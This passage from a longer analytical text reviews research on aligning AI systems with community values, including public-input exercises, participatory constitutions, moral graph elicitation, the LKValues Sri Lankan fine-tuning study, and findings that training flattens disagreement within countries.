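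Among individuals, the two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .13 in one half of the sample and −.01 in the other half, which rated a different selection of values. Between countries, the correlations were .85 and .67. The scales were short and not very reliable, which pushes the individual correlations towards zero, and there were only eight countries. Students in countries that valued tradition more also tended to feel more pressure to value it, but a student could easily feel the pressure without sharing the value. If a chatbot relies on the national average and reminds such a student of her traditions, it adds to the pressure.

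People may also want an AI to stay away from something because it matters to them. In the Google survey of 13 countries, van Liemt and colleagues asked which identities were important to people's culture and which were sensitive for AI to depict. Of those who chose religion or tradition as important, 66% also considered it sensitive, compared with 42% of those who chose the area where they live. The questions were about depicting a culture, though, and people might answer differently about advice.

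Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue that researchers should ask about the values relevant to a particular AI system instead of taking them from general surveys. They cite studies in which attitudes to AI depended on its use, for example in medicine or the military. In their own experiment, they had GPT-4o answer 72 survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. Its similarity to the real answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 when it only picked an option and from 0.63 to 0.71 when it reasoned first, but the margins of error overlapped in every country. When it wrote something longer, such as an editorial, 29% to 40% of the texts took no position that the researchers could classify.

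This shows that the form of a request affects a model's answers. It doesn't show that people want different values from different systems, though that argument is plausible. For example, a Muslim in Cairo may want a Quran study app to encourage prayer but a spreadsheet assistant not to mention it.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes an exercise limited to a single use, chatbots that discuss mental health. Researchers showed a representative sample of Americans some examples, then asked which outcomes a chatbot should achieve or avoid and which values should limit how it does so. People submitted more than 1,000 statements. For a careers chatbot, an interviewer could ask:

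| What the researcher wants to know | Question |
|---|---|
| The person's own value | Should young people follow their parents' wishes when choosing a career? |
| Felt expectation | Do the people around you expect you to think so? |
| Endorsement | When a student asks this chatbot about careers, should it bring up the parents' wishes, discuss them only if the student does, or advise following them? |
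| Limits | Would your answer change if the parents wanted the student to leave school? |

It helps to show people some sample answers, since few have a settled opinion on how a chatbot should behave.

### Focus groups that lead to rules

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, built a procedure around such examples. The team, from Google DeepMind, worked with women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians in the United States, and proceeded in four stages:

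1. Experts on hateful speech listed themes relevant to each group. The researchers had one chatbot provoke another on these themes, then selected 6 to 10 borderline exchanges per session.
2. Forty-four people rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them in eight video groups of 90 minutes each, and rated them again in private. Each person received $150.
3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant found an answer judgmental and mean, for instance, they wrote that the chatbot shouldn't be rude or judgmental. Merging similar rules left 38.
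4. Outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what people had said.

In one exchange, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot replied that after five years in industry he no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge this and referred him to someone who could. Participants in several groups raised similar complaints, and under the final rules, the chatbot must not assume anything about users that they haven't stated.

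The team compared the 38 rules with those that developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set's rules in selected categories.

| Category | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
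| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Respect for rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The exchanges were all about offensive or prejudiced speech, which may have made people think of impartiality. For the same reason, the lack of rules about rights doesn't show that participants thought rights were unimportant. Bergman and colleagues didn't train a model on the rules, and they leave open whether community rules prevent harm better than developers' rules do.

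### Drafting and voting on principles

In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model uses it to judge which of two answers is better, and developers train the model on these judgments. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the principles. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project.

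The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. On Polis, an online platform, participants could agree or disagree with statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After voting on at least 30, they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and anything offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275.

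Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers ranked each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the probabilities that a member of each group $g$ agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

Suppose two-thirds of voters belong to one group and a third to another. In the larger group, 95% support the first of two statements, compared with 50% in the smaller group, while 75% of each group support the second. The first statement wins a simple count by 80% to 75%, but the second wins on group-aware consensus by 0.56 to 0.48, because the formula penalizes low support in either group.

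The researchers kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, which isn't quite right, because a bare majority wasn't enough for a statement to be kept. But the formula protects only groups that the software detects. A religious minority of 3% would probably be placed in one of the two larger groups, and its objections would hardly affect a statement's score.

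About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. To see whether these differences mattered, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did as well as the other model in maths and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

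On political questions, however, the public's model declined to answer more often. This is probably why its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every American political group, from very liberal to very conservative. A developer who judged the model only by its distance from survey answers would have counted this as a failure, even though the model was trained on what Americans want from an AI.

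Impartiality was also prominent in the focus groups, although few people would make it central to their own lives. People don't expect a mother to be impartial between her own child and a stranger's, for example. But they seem to want impartiality from a chatbot, as they do from a referee, and a questionnaire about personal values could easily understate how much they want it.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and they left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested whether the model followed each principle.

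### Interviews about which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that voting of this kind favours vague statements. One principle in the public constitution reads "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." They propose an alternative, moral graph elicitation, which defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, its opening hours are a practical criterion, but whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.

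Five hundred American participants each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering, and about similar choices in their own lives. It summarized the result on a "values card", which participants could edit. Following one card, the chatbot might look for more experienced people in the girl's life who could help her gain perspective. Following another, it might encourage her to make her own choice.

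Next, participants compared the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Each majority judgment became an arrow in a graph. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Support passes along the arrows, so if people judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, some of A's support also reaches C.

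The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89% considered its position fair. On abortion, the value "informed autonomy" rose towards the top as more people took part. It was the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion. Its rank by direct votes slipped slightly over the same period, so the graph seems to have reflected relevant experience that a simple vote count would not have.

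The stories are a serious weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and people may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. A simple check would be to write two versions of each story, one moving from value A to value B and the other from B to A, and assign them at random. If people tend to pick whichever value their story ends on as the wiser one, their votes mostly reflect the story.

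Participants were just as likely to approve a card written for a different question (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are so general that they fit advice on abortion and advice on homework equally well.

The interviews also change what people contribute. If a participant began with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and turned the answers into a more personal value. This makes agreement easier, but it drops the claim about what other people may do, which is the subject of the dispute. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their method can't resolve conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they don't know how the method would work in countries such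 as Nigeria or China.

### Public input since 2025

In 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey in which about 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests. It revised some passages that respondents disagreed with in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Later studies, such as *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), have used CoVal, OpenAI's public-input dataset, to study requests on which people disagree.

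Disagreement seems common once the questions become concrete. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people, and finds open conflict over how human a chatbot should seem and what it should refuse to do. It concludes that the idea of a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that people mostly agreed, probably because a statement like "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" is easier to accept than any particular refusal.

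Outside the United States, researchers have mostly asked communities to judge what a model produces. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities assessed AI-generated stories, first alone and then in 15 focus groups. The groups began with stories they largely agreed on, which gave them a shared vocabulary for discussing the others. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a project in which community members and health practitioners in India helped decide what to test in health chatbots and how to score the answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used ratings in English and German to train models, but the researchers chose the five qualities to be rated, including toxicity and helpfulness.

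Projects less often change a model and then ask the participants what they think of it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project on public space in which people agreed on six criteria in workshops. Researchers then fine-tuned a model on the participants' preferences and had them compare its output with the original model's. Most participants modestly favoured the new version, but two people who had joined after the workshops showed no clear preference.

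Two people are very little evidence, but they raise the possibility that the workshops taught participants to notice improvements that outsiders don't see or care about. A developer should therefore also test the model with community members who didn't take part, without telling them which version is which.

### A voice without power

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. She placed consultation in the middle and called it tokenism when officials could ignore what they heard. Critics now make the same complaint about AI developers. Readers can test this complaint by asking who set the agenda, who could refuse, and whether anything required the developer to act on what people said.

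| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Who could refuse | Was the developer bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman and colleagues | Experts and researchers chose the themes and exchanges; the first session for each community could name missing themes | Individuals could skip questions or leave | No reported commitment to use the rules |
| Huang and colleagues | Researchers wrote 21 opening statements and moderated the rest, which participants wrote | Either opinion group could sink a statement, but participants had no reported vote on the finished constitution | Only to an experiment, not to a product |
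| Klingefjord and colleagues | Researchers chose the three questions; participants supplied the values | Participants could edit their own card and reject a story | No reported commitment to use the graph |

The agenda was partly open in each case. *CALMA* (2025) points out that the focus groups reacted to dialogues researchers had selected using predetermined themes. Anthropic's experiment gave participants more freedom, but moderators removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. The technical reason was sensible, but participants may have cared a good deal about the subject.

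Developers had also made some larger choices before anyone consulted the public. *Desired behaviors* traces the common goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless to a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers. The researchers chose these values because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what the team wanted. Other companies adopted them with small changes.

Nobody in these exercises could refuse the system as a whole. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists the points in AI development at which a group could make decisions together, starting with whether anyone should build the system for that purpose at all. A village might not want a chatbot that gives marriage advice, even if it reflects the village's values, but a workshop on what the chatbot should say gives people no chance to reject it.

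*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way. This is mostly fair but slightly overstated. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the public exercise, and OpenAI changed its Model Spec after its survey. In both cases, the company decided which suggestions to accept.

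OpenAI is open about this arrangement. In October 2026, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built on five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care in their work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, while businesses that build on its models, and their users, give instructions within them. The new version also tells models to follow relevant social norms by default. A community organization that builds its own app can therefore shape how the app treats local values, but it cannot change the boundaries.

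A developer would be reckless to promise in advance to carry out whatever a sample of 1,000 people decides, because the company remains responsible for what its model does and the sample is accountable to nobody. But it can promise to let participants reject the project before the workshops begin, to publish a reason for each suggestion it turns down, and to put the finished text to a vote. A developer that isn't willing to change anything should call the exercise research rather than participation.

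### Values that burden some members of a group

These procedures tend to leave out the hardest cases. Suppose a group votes on whether an AI should help men protect their sisters' honour, and 90% of older men but only 30% of young women agree. If the software treats these men and women as two opinion groups, group-aware consensus is 0.27 and the statement drops out. The specification then doesn't cover the subject, and the model uses its default behaviour.

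One person may hold a value while another bears most of the burden. *Qeirat*, the Iranian value of guarding one's relatives, partner and country, can lead a man to support a sister in trouble or to control whom she meets. Many religions expect chastity, or avoiding sex outside marriage, of both sexes, but families often enforce it mainly against daughters.

Relativists believe that a value gets its authority from the culture that holds it, so outsiders have no neutral position from which to overrule it. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits drafted a statement along these lines in 1947, when the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He feared that a declaration based on Western values would dismiss everyone else's. The same worry applies to an American company whose chatbot tells Iranian families how to live.

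However, relativism depends on knowing what the culture holds, and Iranians disagree among themselves. In 2022 the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the police had arrested over her headscarf, led to months of protests across the country. Relativism also leads to tolerance less directly than it seems to, because if every value is valid only locally, so is the rule that outsiders shouldn't interfere.

Universalists hold that people have certain rights whatever their culture. In a 1999 essay, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that protecting a group's customs often means protecting men's control over women, especially because older men usually speak for the group. Martha Nussbaum adds that people adapt their wishes to what they can get. A woman who has never been able to refuse a custom may say she approves of it, so her approval isn't enough to justify the custom.

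That argument can become condescending. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied women in Cairo who met in mosques in the 1990s and worked hard to become modest, as a religious discipline. Treating their modesty as a symptom of oppression would ignore their own account of it. Everyone's wishes adapt to circumstances, including a secular London banker's, so it is unfair to raise this only against people one disagrees with.

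Deliberative theorists judge whether a decision is legitimate by how the group reached it. Seyla Benhabib, in *The Claims of Culture* (2002), sets three conditions: minorities must have the same rights as the majority, adults must be free to decide whether they belong to a group, and they must be free to leave it. Within these limits, members can argue about their customs and change them. This fits the evidence that cultures contain disagreement. But a young woman who is afraid of her brother won't speak freely in a workshop he attends, and she may not be able to leave the group. Deliberation therefore depends on people already having some basic rights, and in this respect it is closer to universalism than it first appears.

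### Options for the developer

A developer has four main ways to handle such a value. Suppose an AI assistant is built for Iranian users. A man asks it how to read his adult sister's private messages because a stranger has been writing to her. In another conversation, a woman asks it how to tell her brother that she is moving to another city for work.

| Option | Answer to the brother | Answer to the sister | Main weakness |
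|---|---|---|---|
| Explain without advocating | Describes what *qeirat* might ask of him and how his sister might feel | Describes how her brother might see the move | Doesn't settle whether to help him read the messages |
| Defer to the user | Helps him read them | Helps her prepare the conversation | Favours whoever happens to be asking |
| Set a floor of rights | Refuses, and suggests talking to her | Helps, and takes any threat to her seriously | Someone has to choose the rights, and they leave most questions open |
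| Present the internal dispute | Explains that some Iranians would call this protection and others control | Explains that families differ over such moves | Can make abuse look like a difference of opinion |

The four work best together. The floor should come first, because deferring to users is reasonable only when they are deciding about their own lives. Above the floor, the assistant should mostly defer. If a woman wants to remain chaste until marriage and asks how to explain this to a boyfriend, the assistant should help her without lecturing her about autonomy. It should also help a woman who doesn't share that value, without lecturing her about tradition.

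Explanation helps both women, whatever they believe. The sister who is moving away needs a realistic idea of how her brother may react, and simply advising her to assert her rights could put her in danger. The assistant can ask whether she feels safe telling him alone. It should describe the dispute among Iranians when someone asks what is right or what Iranians think, but it needn't do so every time the subject comes up.

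Public input alone is unlikely to provide the floor. None of the 38 rules from the American focus groups fell into the category of respect for rights, and outside experts whom Bergman and colleagues asked to review the rules against legal and human rights standards found some tensions. Bergman and colleagues conclude that deferring to experts may sometimes be necessary, even though it makes the process less participatory. For *qeirat* and chastity, the floor might rule out help with violence, forced marriage, confinement and secret surveillance of another adult. These limits aren't purely a foreign imposition, since Iran voted in 1948 for the Universal Declaration, which requires free consent to marriage and protects privacy.

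The floor should stay low, or it will gradually come to treat every disagreement as a violation of rights. A brother who wants to tell his sister he dislikes her boyfriend isn't violating her rights, and the assistant can help him say it kindly. One way to check a proposed rule is to change the user's nationality. If the assistant refuses to help an Iranian read his sister's messages, it should also refuse to help a father in Ohio secretly track his adult daughter's phone.

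## Writing the specification and training a model on it

The draft entry on *kapwa* mostly recorded what researchers know. Before a model can act on such an entry, somebody has to add an instruction that reflects what people want the assistant to do, along with worked cases, including some in which the value should give way. The developer also has to decide how the entry will reach the model.

### The format of an entry

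Suppose a woman writes to an assistant for users in Mongolia. Her mother needs a knee operation in Ulaanbaatar, and an aunt there has offered them a room for a month, but her mother would rather cancel the operation than impose on the aunt. The woman asks what to write to her aunt. The relevant value is *gai bolokhgüi*. In the entry below, the meaning comes from Berniūnas's research and the rest is fictional.

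| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | *Gai bolokhgüi* (Mongolian) |
| Meaning | Not being a burden or nuisance to others. People connect it with respect. |
| When it applies | Asking for someone's time, money or hospitality, especially if they are older or more senior. |
| Case | A guest who stays for weeks brings food and does housework without being asked. |
| Counter-case | A man hid an illness so that his brother wouldn't have to drive him to hospital. Most interviewees thought he was wrong and that his brother had reason to be hurt. |
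| Conflicts | Gives way to health and to the care of parents. Usually comes before one's own convenience. |
| Who disagrees | Several people under 30 said close relatives needn't think about it at all. |
| Instruction | Take the worry seriously and help make the request easy to grant. Don't suggest going without medical care to spare relatives. |
| Sources and date | 40 free lists, 15 interviews and 12 disputes, Ulaanbaatar, May 2026. No herders took part. Review in May 2028. |

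With this entry, the assistant could help the daughter write a message that gives exact dates and offers to do the cooking. It could also suggest showing the message to her mother, who may worry less once she sees what they are offering in return.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore write values down this way. Participants chose a topic, wrote three to five principles using sentence starters such as "people should avoid", and ranked them. For particular questions, they ranked the values at stake, wrote a suitable answer and listed responses to avoid. They did this separately for their own views and for what they thought their community expected.

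The results suggest that asking about concrete cases is worth the effort. Participants also filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires, and their scores predicted which of two values they would prioritize in a concrete case only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model sorted the participants' value words into Schwartz's categories, so sorting errors may explain some of the failure. Participants' priorities also changed with the topic. On law and justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction, but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity.

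An entry should include people's reasons too, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Two participants, one from Singapore and one from China, thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared about accuracy, while the Chinese participant wanted to protect public order. They would probably disagree about a true report that could cause panic, and a developer who recorded only their answers couldn't predict this.

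### Getting the entry to the model

There are five main ways to apply a specification to a model. The simplest is to put its entries in the system prompt. With retrieval, software searches a collection of entries for those that fit the user's request and adds them to what the model reads. The other three change the model itself. Developers can condense entries into written principles for constitutional AI, collect preference data that record which of two answers people prefer, or fine-tune the model on examples of good answers.

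| Route | Main cost | What survives of the entry | How a community corrects an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Little to set up, but the model reads the text again with every request | Everything, for as many entries as fit | Edit the text, with immediate effect |
| Retrieval | Building and testing the search | Everything, if the search finds the right entry | Edit the entry, with immediate effect |
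| Written principles | A training run with a second model as judge | A sentence or two per value | Edit the principle and wait for retraining |
| Preference data | Paying people for many comparisons, then training | Which answer people preferred, but usually not why | Find the comparisons responsible, replace them and retrain |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Writing and checking examples, then training | Whatever the examples demonstrate, without sources or dates | Find the examples responsible, replace them and retrain |

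Naming a country in the prompt is a poor substitute for a specification entry. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), naming the country moved seven of eight models closer overall to the cultural profiles of six countries, but the models' total distance from Iran's profile grew by about 3.5%. *CoCoA* (2026) reports that asking models to adopt a cultural persona pushed them towards local choices even where nothing in the context called for one. An entry's "when it applies" field should help prevent this.

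Software can also search for the best prompt wording. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), automatically optimized prompts brought models' answers closer to survey results than handwritten prompts did in most settings. But this method needs a numerical target, and if the target is an imported survey, the optimized prompt will have the same gaps as the survey.

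Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, compared prompting and fine-tuning directly. They had models turn World Values Survey answers into written norms for 18 countries, then either put the norms in the prompt or used them to produce fine-tuning examples. They scored the models out of 100 for closeness to each country's most common answers. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 65.55 with neither method, 66.90 after fine-tuning and 68.24 with the norms in the prompt. This is only weak evidence for prompting, because the differences are small and the norms came from a survey. On the smallest model, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than norms in the prompt, perhaps because weaker models make less use of written guidance.

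Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model took one graphics processor and 65 survey questions per country. Computing for a model of that size therefore costs little compared with paying people to write and check good examples.

Preference data lose the most context. Yao's team analysed the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the reasons mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Even among the quarter of pairs whose answers differed most in values, only 10.4% mentioned such agreement. A developer who trains on these choices may mostly be teaching the model to be helpful. It would be better to show people two answers of similar length, accuracy and fluency that differ only in how they treat the value, and ask them why they prefer one.

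For most projects, retrieval is the best place to start, because community members can read the entries and correct them without waiting for a new model. The company can edit the entries just as easily, so the community should insist on a public record of changes. The search should cover situations and cases as well as terms, since the daughter's message didn't contain the term *gai bolokhgüi*. Training makes more sense when a model is given the right entry and still answers badly, which is likely in a language it handles poorly.

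### LKValues: choosing the values

Sinhala, the most widely spoken language in Sri Lanka, is such a language for many models. For *LKValues* (July 2026), Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues surveyed Sri Lankans about their values and fine-tuned models on the results.

The team started with 51 candidate values. Most came from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and the Political Compass, an online political quiz. To find local values, they asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, which values were associated with Sri Lankan society. After removing duplicates, they added 15 of the suggestions, each with its own scenario question.

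Looking beyond the international questionnaires was sensible, but chatbots are a doubtful source because they may repeat the stereotypes in their training data. Agreement among several chatbots is weak confirmation, since they learned from much the same text. Yao and colleagues found that when models simulated members of a culture, the models' answers usually resembled what people believed about their community more than what those people valued themselves. The simulations also tended to match adults under 45 better than older people. Survey respondents could reject a chatbot's suggestion, but the team describes no way for them to add a value that every chatbot had missed.

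The survey had 41 main questions in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and was online for 30 days. The team hoped for 385 respondents and got 205, of whom 162 were Sinhalese and three were Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. For a random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ endorse a value, the margin of error is

$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $z$ depends on the confidence level. Muthugala and colleagues chose 85% confidence ($z=1.44$), which gives about 5 points when $p$ is one half. At the more usual 95% ($z=1.96$), it is about 7 points.

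They kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. With a 7-point margin of error, seven of the 51 values are too close to the cutoff to classify. Belonging, equality, justice and spirituality only just passed, while community, social standing and wealth only just failed. Even that margin is optimistic, because the respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample. If the survey mostly reached educated people in cities, the margin would not account for that bias. A majority threshold also can't show whether respondents share one set of answers, which consensus analysis would have tested.

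Some of the results are hard to believe. Only 8% of respondents endorsed anti-corruption, 11% democracy and 32% peace, although 92% endorsed accountability and 91% non-violence. In 2022, mass protests had forced the president to resign over an economic collapse that many Sri Lankans blamed on corruption and misrule. A question that was badly worded or scored in the wrong direction is a more likely explanation than public indifference to corruption. The team noticed a similar problem with political freedom, which respondents supported more strongly when a question described a situation instead of using the term. They warn against treating the low scores as proof that people don't care. A dozen interviews before the launch would probably have exposed the faulty questions.

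The threshold also had less effect than it should have. The keyword list that the team published for the next stage covers 47 values, and eight of them had failed to meet the threshold, including peace, political freedom and cooperation. One of the published test questions is about peace. Including the eight accidentally restored some values that probably belonged there, but it weakens the claim that the survey determined the content of the training data.

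### LKValues: making the training examples

The team had OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini label each of 73,068 English-language news reports from 2009 to 2023 with the value it illustrated, if any. That left 46,717 reports. The same model turned these into about 150,000 examples, each with a one-sentence situation, a value and a short explanation of how the situation supports the value. The team then translated the examples into Sinhala with Google Translate, using a fixed glossary for the names of values.

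In one example, a university enforces court orders and calls in the police during a student siege. According to the model answer, this supports the Sri Lankan value of authority. The students presumably appealed to a value too, and the team's keyword list includes peaceful protest under non-violence. But the team instructed GPT-5-Mini to write only about support for a value, so no example shows a value being violated or outweighed by another. A model trained on 150,000 such examples may learn to interpret any event in the news as support for a respectable value.

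Machine translation is another problem, because the Sinhala examples reproduce the wording of English reports and of an American model. The keyword list contains some distinctly local ideas, such as *attam* (exchanging farm labour) and *seettu* (neighbours' savings circles), but they appear as keywords for "cooperation", which only 22% of survey respondents endorsed. There is no training data in Tamil, although the survey was available in Tamil.

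Muthugala and colleagues checked their work at several points. Five Sri Lankans from different backgrounds approved the survey as representative. Three Sri Lankan annotators labelled 100 news reports with a value and judged 100 of the generated examples. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.75 to 0.82, but the team doesn't report how often they agreed with GPT-5-Mini. When the team translated 500 Sinhala examples back into English, the average similarity to the originals was 0.86. As with the Chinese word for "immoral", translating back can't show whether a term has the same meaning for Sinhala speakers.

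The team acknowledges many of the limits: the small and unbalanced sample, the majority rule's bias against less popular values, the missing Tamil data, and the lack of examples in which values conflict.

### LKValues: results by model and language

To test the models, the team wrote 1,000 questions in Sinhala and English. Each presents two statements, A and B, and the model must say whether A, B, both or neither is justifiable. The team trained three small models, mixing in 50,000 general Sinhala examples. They updated all the parameters of one model, and also used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

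| Model | Method | English | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | All parameters | 72.9% → 92.5% | 49.1% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | LoRA | 72.9% → 73.9% | 49.1% → 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LoRA | 72.6% → 73.6% | 56.3% → 73.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | LoRA | 81.3% → 73.0% | 65.5% → 40.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | 95.1% | 95.5% |

Much of the Qwen models' large gains in Sinhala came from learning the answer format. Before training, 34.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's Sinhala answers were not one of the four permitted labels. Of its valid answers, 75% (49.1/65.5) were already correct.

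Even 75% may reflect little judgement. The team also reports macro-F1, which averages a model's success on each of the four labels, and for both LoRA-trained Qwen models it was only about 0.21 to 0.23 in English. If A is the right answer to 74% of the questions, a model that always answers A has a macro-F1 of

$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{2\times0.74}{1+0.74}\approx0.21.$$

These two models were therefore probably answering A almost every time in English. The larger one's Sinhala accuracy of 73.5% fits the same explanation. The clearest sign of better judgement is Qwen3.5-4B's English macro-F1 of about 0.85 after full training. Its Sinhala gains over always answering A are more modest, at roughly 6 to 10 points.

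After training, Aya-Expanse got worse at choosing between statements in both languages, often rejecting both when one was right. Yet human raters gave its English explanations of how a situation supports a value 8.8 out of 10, up from 5.3 before training. The training data had taught it to write such explanations, which didn't help it choose. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya-Expanse may need different training settings. That is possible, but training examples that require a choice seem at least as important.

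Gemma-4-31B, which had no Sri Lankan training, outscored every model that had it. A developer who can afford to run a model of that size might do better to give it good entries than to fine-tune a smaller one. Its score also suggests that the questions require little knowledge of Sri Lanka.

The "Sri Lankan" version of the test prompt called for answers based on "Sinhalese Buddhist customs". This left out Tamils and Muslims, whom the survey had included.

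### How fieldwork would have changed the design

Free listing could have replaced the chatbots' suggestions. Researchers might have asked 40 Sinhala speakers and 40 Tamil speakers, including Muslims and people outside the cities, what a good neighbour or a good official should do. They could then have tested the terms these people used in the survey. If *seettu* had come up often, they could have asked respondents what someone owes the savings circle after missing a payment, which is much easier to answer than whether they value cooperation.

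Fieldwork would have changed the training data even more. Instead of one side of 46,717 news reports, the team would have had perhaps 60 disputes, with both sides' arguments and some idea of how each ended. Sinhala and Tamil speakers could have written 20 or 30 realistic requests based on each dispute, along with good and bad answers. That would give only 1,200 to 1,800 requests, but people could check every one, and many would show a value being outweighed.

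News reports do cover far more subjects than 60 disputes can, and processing them takes weeks instead of many months. They could still be useful for finding topics to ask people about.

### How training flattens disagreement

A model trained on accurate data about a community's values can still ignore the community's minorities. Suppose 60% of a group prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and nothing in the prompt indicates which answer a given person prefers. A model that always predicts A is right 60% of the time, while one that gives A and B in their true proportions is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. Any training that rewards correct guesses about individuals therefore favours the model that ignores the minority.

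Two papers from September 2026 show this happening with World Values Survey data. *Aligned but Flattened* fine-tuned six models on answers from 14 countries. All six moved closer to the human answers, but people from different countries became much harder to tell apart in the models' predictions. On a measure of these differences, real people scored 37.9, while the models scored at least 17.5 before training and less than 11 afterwards. The models also used an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people.

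The trained models didn't always settle on the majority's answer. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human sample chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. *Aligned but Flattened* explains this as the models falling back on an option close to most people's answers. That can't be the full explanation, because "trust somewhat" would have scored higher even with partial credit for near misses.

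*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how much variation in answers is lost within countries. Models read short descriptions of real respondents in 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
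|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before instruction training | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised instruction training | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After general preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss of spread occurred when developers trained the model to follow instructions, before any training on survey data. Survey training made the model more accurate but reduced the spread further. For Nigeria, the final figure was 0.11, so the model's answers implied that nearly all Nigerians agreed.

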